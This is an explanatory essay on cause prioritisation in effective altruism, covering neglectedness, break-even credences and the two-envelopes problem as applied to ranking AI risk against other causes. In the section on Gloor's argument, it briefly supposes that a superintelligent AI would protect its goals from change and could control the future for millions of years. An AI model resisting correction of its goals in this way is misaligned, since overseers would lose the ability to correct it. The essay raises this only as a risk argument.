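# Neglectedness, and how sure one must be about AI to rank it as the top cause

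## How causes are compared by importance, tractability and neglectedness

Cause prioritisation means comparing broad problems, such as malaria, factory farming or the risks from artificial intelligence, by how much good an extra dollar or year of work would do on each. The best-known method comes from effective altruism, a movement of people who try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers. They rate each problem on its importance (how much good solving it would do), tractability (how far extra resources would go towards solving it) and neglectedness (how few resources it already receives). They then multiply the ratings, so a high rating on one factor can make up for a low rating on another.

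AI risk is the danger that advanced AI systems cause a catastrophe as bad as human extinction. Someone who is unsure whether it is the most important problem, or who thinks another problem is probably more important, might still rank it first because few people work on it. Whether she should depends on how unsure she is, how few people work on it, and whether neglectedness deserves the weight that the method gives it.

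In 2016, 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, used the three factors to score ten problem areas. Effective Altruism Concepts' *80,000 Hours focus area recommendations* reports that AI risk came first, with a score that made it over a thousand times more promising than health in developing countries, which came last.

### What a cause is, and why people compare causes

A cause is a broad problem to which people can direct money and work, and how broadly to define it is a matter of convenience. GiveWell, a charity evaluator, ran a project called GiveWell Labs to find good causes for large donors. In *Refining the Goals of GiveWell Labs* (2013), GiveWell co-founder Holden Karnofsky defined a cause as a set of problems whose workers are likely to deal with one another and whose projects require overlapping knowledge to evaluate. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for strategically selecting a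 cause* (2013) similarly describes the people who work on a cause as sharing knowledge, skills and core values.

GiveWell looked first for the best charities and then for the best projects before it turned to causes. It found that it could hardly judge a project without knowing the field, including who the other funders were and what they declined to fund. Its staff's opinions of projects in unfamiliar fields changed greatly with each new piece of information. Getting to know a field takes years, so a funder has to choose fields before choosing grants.

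People choosing a career face the same problem more acutely, since a person can learn only one or two fields well. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* suggests that the choice of problem may affect how much good a person does in her career more than anything else. Her ranking need not match a donor's, because people with different skills, such as a virologist and a lobbyist, contribute different things to the same cause, while every donor's dollar buys the same amount. 80,000 Hours therefore adds a fourth factor, personal fit, when it advises individuals, but leaves it out when it compares problems.

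### From a checklist to a formula

The method grew out of dissatisfaction with how foundations choose. Karnofsky (2012), in *Strategic cause selection*, described the usual sequence: a philanthropist picks causes "from the heart", and the foundation's staff then work out a strategy and look for grantees. He guessed that most of the variation in how much good philanthropists do comes from that first, largely unexamined choice. His list of what makes a good cause, which Open Philanthropy later republished, had four entries:

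- a large gap between the world as it is and the world as it could be;
- little prospect that markets, voters or local charity will close the gap;
- a shortage of other strong philanthropists;
- good results from the strong philanthropists already there.

A preference for causes with other successful funders is in tension with a preference for causes with few funders. The three criteria Karnofsky later settled on do not include the first preference.

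A week later, Karnofsky (2012), in *GiveWell Labs Update and Priority Causes*, reduced strategic choice to "potential impact" and "underinvestment by other philanthropists". He thought that global catastrophic risks did well on both. Philanthropists gave moderate amounts to work on climate change, but of the 82 foundations he examined, only two worked on nuclear non-proliferation and one on biological threats. None worked on any other global catastrophic risk, a category that includes AI risk.

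By December 2013, 80,000 Hours was advising readers to look for causes that are important, tractable and uncrowded, and it credited these terms to GiveWell Labs. Karnofsky (2014), in *Narrowing down U.S. Policy Areas*, explained the three factors in terms of political campaigns: how much a victory would benefit people, how likely a victory is, and how much of the existing advocacy already pushes for the same thing. He thought he could judge each factor only roughly, and he warned that they overlap, because gaps in existing efforts are themselves a reason to hope that a newcomer will make progress. So instead of multiplying the factors, he looked for causes that clearly stood out on one and compared well on the other two with causes that had a similar strength.

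80,000 Hours turned this checklist into a calculation. According to the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, Robert Wiblin wrote the first version in April 2016. *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems* describes a rewrite that changed tractability from a qualitative score to the percentage of a problem that doubling the resources would solve, which made multiplying the three factors exact.

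GiveWell Labs became Open Philanthropy and then Coefficient Giving, which still uses the three criteria. Its *Strategic Cause Selection* (November 2025) says that it now gives importance significantly more weight than it did a decade ago and tractability somewhat less, and that it will fund work in a crowded field if the field is important enough.

### The three ratios

A donor wants to know how much good an extra dollar would do. She can sometimes estimate this directly, as health economists do when they calculate the cost of adding a year of healthy life. She usually can't do this for political advocacy or original research, but she can assess importance, tractability and neglectedness instead. Oehlsen (2024) states in *Philanthropic Cause Prioritization* that Open Philanthropy treated these three factors as proxies for expected cost-effectiveness, not as goals in themselves. 80,000 Hours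 defines each factor as a ratio.

| Factor | Ratio | In plain words |
|---|---|---|
| Importance, or scale | good done ÷ % of the problem solved | How good would it be to solve the problem, or a given share of it? |
| Tractability, or solvability | % of the problem solved ÷ % increase in resources | If resources doubled, what share of the problem would that solve? |
| Neglectedness | % increase in resources ÷ extra dollar | How large an increase is one more dollar? |

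Multiplying the three ratios cancels most of their terms. "% of the problem solved" is the denominator of importance and the numerator of tractability, and "% increase in resources" is the denominator of tractability and the numerator of neglectedness. The product is the good done per extra dollar.

In the formula, neglectedness is the fraction by which one more dollar would increase a cause's resources. If the cause already receives R dollars a year, that fraction is 1/R, so anyone who knows what a field spends can calculate it. 80,000 Hours puts annual spending on global health at about $300 billion and on fighting factory farming at under $100 million, which makes factory farming at least 3,000 times more neglected.

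Because such differences are so large, 80,000 Hours scores the factors on a logarithmic scale, where two extra points mean a factor of ten and the scores are added instead of multiplied. Scale runs from 0 to 16 points, neglectedness from 0 to 12 and solvability from 0 to 8, so neglectedness can outweigh up to a millionfold difference in importance. 80,000 Hours has reasonable confidence in a ranking when two problems are four points apart, and treats a gap of three points or fewer as a close call. It does not believe that some problems are 10,000 times better to work on than others, even when their scores differ by that much.

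The terms cancel only if all three ratios refer to the same problem, so the importance of global health can't be combined with the budget for malaria. The result also depends on whose money is counted in R. Biomedical researchers who have no interest in ageing still make discoveries that help to slow it. 80,000 Hours leaves such indirect effort out of neglectedness and accounts for it under tractability, reasoning that doubling direct effort will solve less of a problem if others have already tried many of the promising approaches.

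### Logarithmic returns

Marginal value is the good that the next dollar does, while average value is the total good done divided by the total dollars spent. The two can differ greatly. Mass immunisation of children is among the most effective things anyone has done for global health, so its average value is very high, but governments and large foundations already pay for it, and a new donor may find little left to fund. According to 80,000 Hours' *How to choose which world problem to focus on*, wider vaccination in sub-Saharan Africa in the 2000s would have saved a life for about $300 in today's money, while the cheapest life-saving programmes now cost around $3,000 per life saved.

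Economists call this pattern diminishing returns. People tend to take the best opportunities first, leaving worse ones for those who come later. The vaccination figures show that returns fell but not what curve they followed, and the formula is most useful when they follow one particular curve.

Returns are logarithmic when every doubling of resources achieves the same amount. For example, going from $10 million to $20 million might solve 5% of the problem, and going from $20 million to $40 million another 5%. The second step costs twice as much for the same progress, so each dollar in it does half as much. Let V be the value of solving the whole problem, k the share that each doubling solves, and R the current resources. The total good done then grows as V × k × log₂(R), and the value of the next dollar is the slope of that curve, about 1.44 × V × k ÷ R. Marginal value is therefore inversely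 proportional to resources, so if a problem's resources grow tenfold, the next dollar does a tenth as much good.

The three ratios multiply to give good done per dollar, whatever the shape of the returns curve. If returns are logarithmic, tractability stays the same however much money a cause already has, so crowding affects the value of the next dollar only through neglectedness. On a different curve, tractability would change as money came in, and this is one of the points on which critics attack the criterion.

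River fever and marsh fever are two invented diseases. Ending either one would give people a million years of healthy life. Doubling the budget for either would solve 5% of the problem, which is worth 50,000 healthy years. River fever receives $100 million a year and marsh fever receives $10 million.

| | River fever | Marsh fever |
|---|---|---|
| Current budget | $100 million | $10 million |
| Cost of doubling it | $100 million | $10 million |
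| Healthy years from the doubling | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Average per extra $1 million, over the doubling | 500 | 5,000 |
| From the first extra $1 million | about 720 | about 6,900 |

An extra dollar does about ten times as much good when spent on marsh fever as on river fever. For the first extra million dollars, the ratio is slightly below ten because returns diminish as marsh fever's smaller budget grows. The tenth extra million spent on marsh fever yields about 3,700 healthy years, and once its budget reaches $100 million, an extra dollar does equal good on either disease. A large enough difference in importance would also cancel the advantage. At the current budgets, this would happen if river fever caused ten times as much harm.

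80,000 Hours regards this curve as the most plausible and the most widely used, but allows that returns may diminish faster or slightly slower. It also allows that returns can increase for a while, especially inside a single organisation or in a field of fewer than a hundred people, where each newcomer may make the others more productive. This is modest support for an assumption that the calculation depends on so heavily. The rule that an extra dollar does a tenth as much good when a cause has ten times the money is best treated as a default, to be dropped when there is better information about a particular cause.

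The meaning of R also depends on the kind of work. Bednets wear out after about two years, so R for a new net is the money spent on nets in the same two years. A malaria vaccine needs developing only once, so R is all the money ever spent on the research. Much of the work on AI risk is research, so its total spending to date may be a better measure of R than its latest annual budget.

### Three things people mean by "neglected"

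In the formula, a cause is neglected if it gets few resources in absolute terms. The EA Forum wiki entry *Neglectedness* also uses this sense, defining neglectedness by the amount of resources a problem currently gets. Lead poisoning was neglected in this sense. It kills over 1.5 million people a year, and Coefficient Giving estimates that philanthropists spent only $10–15 million a year on it before 2024.

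However, people often call a cause neglected when it gets less than it deserves. Cancer kills roughly eight times as many people as tuberculosis and, on Coefficient Giving's figures, attracts roughly a hundred times the research money, so cancer research gets about twelve times as much per death. Tuberculosis research is neglected in this sense, even though it receives some $800 million a year, which makes it a fairly crowded field on the 80,000 Hours scale. Measuring neglectedness this way means dividing importance by resources. Multiplying the result by importance again counts importance twice, so a cause ten times as big as another with the same resources scores a hundred times as high.

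A cause can also be neglected because other funders care less about it than a given donor does. 80,000 Hours uses the rule of thumb that a person who values something X times as much as the average person should expect working on it to do X times as much good by her own standards. The reasoning is roughly that if other people move their money between causes until the last dollar given to each does equal good by their standards, a person who values one cause's beneficiaries ten times as highly will see ten times as much good in the next dollar given to it. The rule assumes that other people spend in line with their own values, which is a generous assumption about charitable giving.

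A cause can be short of money without being undervalued. Perpetual motion machines, for example, get no funding and deserve none. 80,000 Hours therefore treats a small budget as a good sign only where others have stayed away for bad reasons, particularly because they do not value the people who would benefit. It thinks society dramatically undervalues future generations, who would never live if humanity went extinct. On that view, AI risk could attract a great deal of money and no longer be neglected in the formula's sense, yet remain undervalued.

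### Credence and expected value

So far, the importance of each cause has been a known number. The importance of AI risk is uncertain, and the method represents that uncertainty with probabilities.

A credence is the probability a person gives to a claim. Someone with a credence of 70% that it will rain tomorrow thinks rain is more likely than not but that a dry day is still quite possible. People can also have credences about one-off events, such as AI causing a catastrophe this century, although they can't determine the figure from a record of past cases.

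80,000 Hours scores problems by expected value, which is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A research project with a 10% chance of solving a whole problem, and otherwise no effect, gets the same score as a programme that is certain to solve a tenth of it. Some people would prefer the certain tenth. 80,000 Hours grants that the two may not be equally valuable, but considers treating them as equal a good enough approximation for comparing causes.

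The same formula can account for uncertainty about importance. Suppose doctors disagree about whether marsh fever does as much lasting harm as river fever or none at all. A donor who thinks these equally likely gives marsh fever an expected importance of 500,000 healthy years, half that of river fever. Marsh fever is still ten times as neglected, and she thinks it is just as tractable if the harm is real. By the formula, her next dollar therefore does about five times as much expected good on marsh fever, even though she is certain that it is not the more important disease.

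## How a credence about AI becomes a place in the ranking

A donor who is unsure about AI can reason as she would about marsh fever, but being 30% sure that AI is the most important problem isn't enough to rank it. She also needs to know how much more good her dollar would do on AI than elsewhere if it is the most important problem, and how much good it would do on AI if it isn't.

### Probably best and best in expectation

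People who say they are unsure about AI often fail to distinguish three things: the probability that AI is the top cause, the spread of their beliefs about how important it is, and the expected marginal value of work on it. Only the last determines the ranking. Two invented cases show why. In both, the next dollar given to the best alternative is certain to do one unit of good.

| Invented case | Chance that AI work is valuable | Good done by the next dollar if it is | Good done if it isn't | Expected good | AI's rank |
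|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long shot | 20% | 10 | 0 | 2 | First |
| Narrow favourite | 70% | 1.1 | 0 | 0.77 | Second |

With the long shot, moving a dollar from the alternative to AI has an 80% chance of losing one unit and a 20% chance of gaining nine. The average gain is one unit, so AI ranks first even though it is probably the worse cause. With the narrow favourite, moving a dollar has a 70% chance of gaining 0.1 units and a 30% chance of losing one unit, so a donor who backs AI because it is probably better loses an average of 0.23 units per dollar.

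The probability that AI is the top cause also depends on how many causes it is compared with. A donor might think AI has a 60% chance of ranking above malaria but only a 15% chance of ranking above all twenty causes on a longer list. A dollar she gave to AI would do the same good in either case.

The spread of a donor's beliefs doesn't change the ranking if the average stays the same. Someone who is sure that the next dollar does two units of good on AI ranks AI the same as the long-shot donor does. But a wide spread makes the average easy to get wrong, especially on a logarithmic scale like the one 80,000 Hours uses. St Jules (2020), in *Biases in our estimates of Scale, Neglectedness and Solvability?*, gives the example of a quantity with a 10% chance of being a billion and a 90% chance of being a million. Its expected value is about 101 million. Someone who converts the two possibilities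 to scores and averages the scores gets the equivalent of about 2 million, fifty times too low. On the 80,000 Hours scale, the error is 3.4 points, more than the gap the organization treats as a close call.

The remedy is to average first and then take logarithms. Scoring by the typical case gives too low a score to causes whose value lies mostly in unlikely outcomes, which may include AI work. St Jules adds that people may be too credulous about high-risk, high-reward causes, which would raise their scores.

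### The break-even credence

AI ranks first for a donor whose credence that AI is greatly important is above the break-even credence. At the break-even credence, the next dollar does as much expected good on AI as on the best alternative. Under logarithmic returns, the good done by the next dollar is proportional to V × k ÷ R, where V is importance, k is tractability and R is current resources.

Let V₁, k₁ and R₁ be these quantities for AI, on the supposition that AI is as important as its advocates believe, and let V₀, k₀ and R₀ be the same quantities for the alternative. Let p be the donor's credence that the advocates are right, and suppose for now that AI work is worthless if they are wrong. The two causes then tie when

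p × V₁ × k₁ ÷ R₁ = V₀ × k₀ ÷ R₀

Solving for p gives the break-even credence:

p = (V₀ × k₀) ÷ (V₁ × k₁) × (R₁ ÷ R₀)

To find the threshold, the donor multiplies importance by tractability for each cause and divides the alternative's product by AI's. She then multiplies the result by the ratio of AI's resources to the alternative's. If her credence is higher than this threshold, AI ranks above the alternative. The three illustrative cases below assume that both causes are equally tractable.

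| AI's importance, relative to the alternative's | AI's resources, relative to the alternative's | Break-even credence |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | one fifth | 1/10 × 1/5 = 2% |
| 10 times | twice | 1/10 × 2 = 20% |
| twice | twice | 1/2 × 2 = 100% |

When AI is twice as important and has twice the resources, even a donor who is certain about AI has no reason to prefer it. If AI had three times the resources, the formula would give a threshold of 150%, so no credence would be high enough.

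The two cases with tenfold importance differ only in how much money AI already has. A donor with a credence of 10% would rank AI first if it had a fifth of the alternative's resources and second if it had twice the alternative's resources, even if her credence stayed the same. Her ranking would switch when the two budgets were equal. Neglectedness can therefore lead a doubtful person to rank AI first, but that ranking can change as AI's funding grows relative to the alternative's. Which case is closest to the truth depends on actual spending. If returns are not logarithmic, the formula still holds as long as the donor measures each cause's tractability at its present budget.

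The credence p is easy to confuse with the probability of an AI catastrophe. A donor might think a catastrophe would do 1,000 units of harm and has a 5% chance of happening unless someone prevents it. She can enter 1,000 as the importance and 5% as the credence, or multiply them first and enter 50 as the importance with a credence of 100%. If she enters 50 and multiplies by 5% again, she gets 2.5 and has counted her doubt twice.

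The break-even credence also depends on the assumption that AI work is worthless if its advocates are wrong. Some of it might still do good, for example by making ordinary software more reliable, and some might do harm. St Jules suspects that people who score causes on a logarithmic scale forget about harm, because a negative number has no logarithm. Suppose the next dollar does one unit of good if spent on the alternative. Spent on AI, it does H units if the advocates are right and L units if they are wrong, where L is negative if the work does harm. The break-even credence is then (1 − L) ÷ (H − L). With H at 10, it is 10% if AI work is otherwise worthless, about 5% if it otherwise does half a unit of good, and about 14% if it otherwise does half a unit of harm. The possibility of modest harm therefore raises the required credence, but not to a very high level, at least when the upside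 is this large.

An error in estimating resources changes the break-even credence in proportion. Lizka's *ITN 201 pitfalls in ITN BOTECs*, an essay about rough calculations with the three factors, warns that people can easily judge the importance of a broad problem but count only the work done under its label. If someone considered the importance of all AI risk but counted only a few specialist organisations, missing three quarters of the relevant money, their break-even credence would be a quarter of what it should be.

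### When importance and tractability are correlated

A donor who is unsure about both importance and tractability might average each one and multiply the averages. This gives the right answer only if the two are uncorrelated. The average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance, which is positive when the two tend to be high together and negative when one tends to be high where the other is low. St Jules concludes that multiplying the averages overstates a cause's value when importance and tractability are negatively correlated, and understates it when they are positively correlated.

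In an invented example, AI is equally likely to become moderately powerful or extremely powerful. Solving the problem is worth 20 units of good in the first case and 180 in the second, an average of 100. Doubling the resources solves 5% of the problem on average. Multiplying the averages gives 5 units of good from a doubling, but the true figure depends on how much of the problem a doubling would solve in each case.

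| Relation between importance and tractability | Share solved if AI is moderately powerful | Share solved if AI is extremely powerful | True expected good from a doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardest to influence where it matters most | 9% | 1% | 1.8 |
| Unrelated | 5% | 5% | 5 |
| Easiest to influence where it matters most | 1% | 9% | 8.2 |

If the alternative had an equally large budget and doubling it did 3 units of good, AI would rank second in the top row and first in the other two. A donor who multiplied the averages would rank AI first in all three.

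St Jules thinks that how powerful AI becomes probably affects both its importance and its tractability, but leaves open whether the two are positively or negatively correlated. The correlation could be negative, because extremely powerful systems may be harder to test and control. It could also be positive, if the danger is greatest where developers have skipped simple precautions that a little money would pay for. The break-even formula accounts for either correlation as long as k₁ is the tractability of AI risk in the worlds where AI matters greatly. A donor who believes the top row of the table but enters the 5% average for k₁ instead of the 1% gets a break-even credence five times too low.

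St Jules shows that the error has no general upper limit. If tractability can vary only within a fixed range, the error is limited, because the true value must lie between the average importance multiplied by the lowest possible tractability and the average importance multiplied by the highest. In the invented example, this range is 1 to 9 units.

A common rule of thumb is that the tractability of most problems falls within a hundredfold range. Lizka summarises the argument for it. Under logarithmic returns, if a problem is ten times less tractable than normal, it takes ten doublings of resources, or roughly a thousandfold increase, to make the progress that one doubling makes on a normal problem. Few solvable problems seem that hard. But the rule can fail when the available work can address only a small part of a problem, and Lizka doubts that any amount of technical alignment research (research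 on making AI systems do what people intend) could bring the risk from rogue AI agents close to zero. So a donor can't assume that the tractability of AI risk stays within the usual range in the scenarios that worry her most.

The resources a cause receives may also be correlated with its importance. St Jules points out that neglectedness should in theory include future work, and that larger and more solvable problems will probably attract more of it. Suppose a donor expects AI work to end up with half the alternative's resources if AI proves unimportant and twice as much if it proves very important. Only the second figure belongs in the formula, because her dollar does good only in the worlds where AI matters. If AI in those worlds is ten times as important as the alternative and equally tractable, her break-even credence is 20%, whereas the lower figure would give 5%.

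A person's mistakes about the factors may be related even where the factors are not. Someone who finds AI risk gripping may overrate its importance, overrate its tractability and overlook some of the money already going to it. If she is wrong by a factor of two on each, the errors multiply to a factor of eight, and a break-even credence that should be 16% comes out at 2%. Lizka recommends asking which outlook would push several inputs in the same direction, and recalculating with that outlook in mind, instead of varying the inputs one at a time.

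### How averaging ratios can favour both sides

Suppose, again for illustration, that a donor thinks AI work is equally likely to be ten times as valuable as the alternative or a tenth as valuable. The average of 10 and 0.1 is 5.05, so AI work looks about five times as valuable as the alternative. But if she measures the alternative against AI work instead, the two possible ratios are again 0.1 and 10, so the alternative looks about five times as valuable as AI work.

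Philosophers call this the two-envelopes problem. One envelope holds twice as much money as the other, and a person picks one at random. She may switch before opening it. If her envelope holds x, the other is equally likely to hold 2x or half of x, which gives an average of 1.25x. So it seems she should switch and then, by the same argument, switch back.

Shiller (2024), in *The Moral Two Envelopes Problem and the Moral Weights Project*, supposes that the envelopes hold $10 and $20. Switching then either gains or loses $10, so it makes no difference on average. The argument for switching goes wrong because it treats x as the same amount in both cases, when x is $10 if she gains and $20 if she loses.

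Ackermans (2025), in *Four Formal Versions of The Two-Envelope Paradox*, attributes the paradox to an invalid decision rule, which is to switch whenever the average ratio of the other envelope's amount to one's own is greater than one. The average ratio is correctly calculated as 1.25, but the relevant figure is the average amount in the other envelope divided by the average amount in one's own, which is $15 divided by $15, or one. Similarly, a donor should work out the expected value of each cause first and then compare them.

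The two calculations disagree because the average of an inverse is not the inverse of the average. *1/E(X) is not E(1/X)* explains that, for a positive quantity, the average of one divided by the quantity is at least as large as one divided by its average, and the two are equal only when the quantity is constant. The gap tends to grow with uncertainty. If AI were equally likely to be twice or half as valuable as the alternative, the average ratio of AI's value to the alternative's would be 1.25, and so would the average ratio of the alternative's value to AI's. If AI were equally likely to be a hundred times or a hundredth as valuable, both averages would be about 50. So the less a donor knows about AI, the more impressive the mistaken arguments for and against it look.

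Similar mistakes occur in ordinary charity evaluation. *Probability distributions of Cost-Effectiveness can be misleading* considers a programme with a 4.8% chance of saving 1,000 lives and a 95.2% chance of saving one. If it cost $10,000, a figure chosen here for illustration, it would save about 49 lives on average, at about $204 each. Averaging the cost per life across the two outcomes gives about $9,520 instead, which would make an excellent programme look poor.

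### What resolves the problem

A donor who knows only that AI is equally likely to be ten times or a tenth as valuable as the alternative can't rank the two, because at least three sets of values fit what she knows and each gives a different ranking.

| What varies (invented figures) | If AI is the better cause | If the alternative is better | Expected value of AI | Expected value of the alternative |
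|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only AI's value | AI 10, alternative 1 | AI 0.1, alternative 1 | 5.05 | 1 |
| Only the alternative's value | AI 1, alternative 0.1 | AI 1, alternative 10 | 1 | 5.05 |
| Both values | AI 10, alternative 1 | AI 1, alternative 10 | 5.5 | 5.5 |

Shiller makes the same point with two charities, one that fights tuberculosis and one that removes lead. An infallible oracle tells a donor that a donation to the tuberculosis charity is worth either ten times as much as one to the lead charity or half as much, with equal probability. If learning the true ratio would change only her opinion of the lead charity, a tuberculosis donation stays fixed at 1 and a lead donation is worth 0.1 or 2. That averages 1.05, so the lead charity is slightly better. If learning the ratio would change only her opinion of the tuberculosis charity, a lead donation stays fixed at 1 and a tuberculosis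 donation is worth 10 or 0.5. That averages 5.25, so the tuberculosis charity is much better. To compare the charities, she therefore has to ask which of her beliefs the true ratio would change.

For AI and malaria, that question often has a clear answer. If the donor doubts whether AI systems will become dangerous, resolving that doubt would teach her a lot about the value of AI work but very little about how many children a bednet saves. She can therefore hold the value of malaria work fixed, as in the top row, and AI comes out ahead by 5.05 to 1. The long-shot and narrow-favourite cases also rely on this, since both hold the value of the alternative at one unit.

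The value of malaria work depends partly on what happens with AI. A child saved by a bednet would gain fewer years of life if an AI catastrophe soon followed, so bednets do less good in some of the worlds where AI matters most. This doesn't bring the paradox back, because the donor can estimate the healthy years each cause would add in each possible world, average them for each cause, and compare the averages.

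Ackermans proves that a unit that varies is still safe to use if the possibilities can be divided into cases where each option is a constant multiple of the unit, and the unit has the same nonzero expected size in every case. The total in the two envelopes meets both conditions. A person's own envelope holds a third of the total in one case and two thirds in the other, and the other envelope holds the rest, so the two correctly come out equal in expected value. The amount in her own envelope fails the second condition, because it is larger on average when she holds the better envelope.

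### When the doubt is about morality

Many people who are unsure about AI agree about the facts but disagree about how much future generations matter, which makes it much harder to fix a unit. Reducing Suffering's *Two envelopes problem for brain size and moral uncertainty*, an essay by Brian Tomasik, explains why, using a choice between sparing one human or two elephants the same temporary pain. Suppose one moral view counts every animal equally and another weights each animal by its number of neurons. The essay gives an elephant a quarter as many neurons as a human, so helping the elephants is twice as good as helping the human on the first view and half as good on the second.

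Averaging would work if the disagreement were about a fact, such as how much pleasure an elephant's brain produces on an agreed measure, because both animals would then have values on one scale. But each moral view has its own scale, and multiplying all of a view's values by 1,000 changes the average without changing what that view recommends. In the essay's example, when a human is worth 1 on both views, the elephants have an expected value of 1.25 and come first. Multiplying the neuron-counting view's values by 1,000 raises the human's expected value to 500.5 and the elephants' to only 251, so the human comes first. Tomasik argues that no multiplier is correct, so any average across moral views contains an arbitrary choice.

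Open Philanthropy met this problem in 2018 while deciding how to divide its money between causes. In its update on that work, Karnofsky compared a view on which a chicken's life counts for at least 1% as much as a human's with a view on which it counts for nothing. If value is measured in human lives, even a 10% credence in the animal-friendly view favours spending heavily on chickens. If it is measured in chicken lives, a 10% credence in the human-centred view favours spending heavily on humans instead, because that view makes a human worth an astronomical number of chickens. Karnofsky found the human measure more intuitive, since the animal-friendly view does seem to imply that more value is at stake in the world, but he knew of no clear principle for choosing it.

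He thought a similar analysis applied to future generations, which bears directly on AI. He put the chance at "easily over 10%" that he would eventually come to believe preventing extinction is worth at least a trillion times more than a count of lives saved today would imply. How much this credence affects the ranking depends on the unit used to compare the two views. If saving a life today is worth the same on both, and his figures are taken as exactly 10% and a trillion, the expected value of preventing extinction is about 100 billion times the simple count. That would outweigh almost any difference in resources. If preventing extinction is instead worth the same on both, saving a life today is worth a trillionth as much on the view that favours future generations as on the other view. The expected value of saving that life is then about 90% of its value on the other view, so the 10% credence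 barely affects the ranking.

Some recent work tries to justify a particular unit. Shiller compares moral scales to Celsius and Fahrenheit, which anyone can convert between using two shared points. For comparisons between species, he proposes setting non-existence at zero and human welfare at one, on the grounds that people know how good and bad their own experiences feel whatever theory of the brain is true. How much a chicken can suffer then becomes a factual question. St Jules (2024) defends a similar answer in *Solution to the two envelopes problem for moral weights*, having been very sceptical of such comparisons until late 2023.

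St Jules finds their answer less compelling for the dispute between total utilitarianism and person-affecting views. Total utilitarianism holds that adding happy people makes the world better, while person-affecting views hold that roughly only effects on people who will exist anyway count. The two views may ground value in different things. If so, knowing how one's own pain feels would not give them a shared unit. This dispute is close to the one that decides how much extinction matters beyond the deaths it would cause, so the most promising solution in this literature is weakest where the case for AI depends on people who might never exist.

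A donor can keep her doubts about the facts separate from her moral doubts. Suppose her 20% credence that AI is very important combines a 40% credence that the danger is real with a 50% credence that future generations matter enormously. She can put the 40% directly into the break-even formula, but to use the 50% she also needs an exchange rate between the moral views. She should state that rate, because someone with the same credences and a different rate could reach the opposite ranking. Open Philanthropy preferred not to rest everything on such a rate and planned to divide its money between worldviews.

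Part of the case for AI work doesn't depend on such a rate. Karnofsky noted in 2018 that a large enough reduction in catastrophic risk could be worthwhile for the present generation's sake alone. A donor who counts only people alive today can measure both AI work and malaria work in years of healthy life, so her remaining doubts are about facts. But far less is at stake when she leaves out future generations, so her break-even credence is higher.

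## The view that a modest credence is enough

Many people who rank AI first think a doubter could do the same while keeping most of her doubts. Suppose the next dollar spent on AI does H times as much good as it would on the best alternative if these people are right, and no good if they are wrong. The break-even credence is then 1/H, so even a 1% credence is enough if H is above 100. Anyone who holds this view needs a reason to think H is large. Some point to how much of the future AI could shape, others to how few people work on the problem.

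### AI as a lever on the future

In *Altruists Should Prioritize Artificial Intelligence* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2016), Lukas Gloor bases his case for prioritizing AI, by which he means general systems that match or exceed human intelligence, on the size of the future. He expects the far future to contain vastly more suffering than the next few decades, because sentient beings may exist for millions of years and spread into space. He also expects few people to work on the far future, because politicians worry about the next election, scientists about the next grant, and companies about profits in the foreseeable future.

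Nobody can predict the far future, but Gloor argues that altruists don't have to predict it in detail if they can influence something that will last and will respond to events as they happen. The framers of the US Constitution did this, and so did the founders of the League of Nations, which failed to prevent the next war but shaped the United Nations. He thinks shaping a superintelligent AI would have a much stronger effect, because the AI would protect its own goals from change and might control the future for millions or billions of years.

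Even on very conservative assumptions, Gloor puts the chance that machines will surpass human intelligence this century above 15%. If machines never do, he argues, whatever altruists achieve now will fade as societies change or collapse, which limits the good they can do. On this argument, altruists should plan for the futures that contain superintelligent AI, even if they think those futures are less likely. Gloor's 15% now looks low, since AI experts and skilled forecasters in a 2022 tournament both put the chance of powerful AI by 2100 at around 90%, according to 80,000 Hours' *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*.

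This argument can also persuade people who see no value in adding happy people to the world. An AI with badly chosen goals might create enormous numbers of suffering minds, which someone who cares only about suffering would want to prevent.

But a donor's dollar might do nothing to change a superintelligence's goals, even if those goals matter for a billion years. Gloor concedes that human values may not affect an AI's goals at all if researchers never learn how to instil them. He gives a reason to think the problem's importance is enormous, but leaves its tractability open. He wants altruists to choose projects by their effects on futures with superintelligent AI, though he doesn't think this means everyone should work on AI directly.

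### A 1% risk and a few hundred workers

Some effective altruists make a shorter argument that doesn't appeal to the far future. They think a 1% chance that AI will kill everyone within a person's lifetime is reason enough for her to work on preventing it, if fewer than 500 people in the world are doing so. One per cent of 8 billion people is 80 million expected deaths, or 160,000 for each of 500 workers. They think most disagreement about AI is about facts. In their experience, people who really believe the 1% figure usually reach the same conclusion, whatever they think about future generations.

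The 160,000 is an average, but the value of one more career depends on how much risk the 501st worker would remove. If returns are logarithmic and doubling the workforce removes 5% of the risk, she removes about 0.014% of it and saves about 11,500 expected lives. If doubling the workforce removes only 0.05% of the risk, she still saves about 115. For comparison, someone who gives $10,000 a year for forty years to charities that save a life for $4,000 saves 100. These figures are invented, but they show that the argument can hold even under very pessimistic assumptions about tractability.

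This view fails if the work does no good on balance, a possibility that people in the field take seriously. Some doubt that most of what is called safety research reduces the risk from AI, and many think careless work could increase it. A second difficulty is that someone who already works on factory farming can say her problem is important and neglected too.

*Preventing an AI-related catastrophe* (Hilton, 2022) estimated that the world spent about $50 million on reducing the worst risks from AI in 2020. Work against factory farming gets under $100 million a year, so AI was less than twice as neglected. That is a very small advantage compared with the several thousandfold one AI had over global health. To rank AI above factory farming, a donor therefore has to believe that AI is more important or more tractable.

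Hilton wrote his article as 80,000 Hours' main case for working on AI. He put the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI within a hundred years at around 10%, meaning human extinction or an equally severe and permanent loss of control over the future. He was open to figures as low as 0.5% or well above 50%. He estimated that about 300 people worked directly on the problem, with a 90% confidence interval from 100 to 1,500, and he thought it was moderately tractable, though he was highly uncertain. On that basis, he concluded that AI may be the world's most pressing problem.

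80,000 Hours is more confident in the current version, where it calls the challenges from AI the most pressing problems facing humanity. It estimates that a few thousand people work on them but still considers them severely neglected, pointing out that one environmental charity, the Nature Conservancy, employs 3,000 to 4,000 people.

The newer article also uses a 10% figure, but it means something different from Hilton's. 80,000 Hours thinks people should prepare for AI to transform the world rapidly even if the chance of this is only about 10%. A problem can be worth preparing for without being the best use of the next dollar, as 80,000 Hours acknowledges. It expects the risks to be lower if AI changes the world slowly or only a little, and it admits that uncertainty about the speed and size of the change makes AI harder to compare with problems such as factory farming.

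### Why a small chance of high stakes can decide the total

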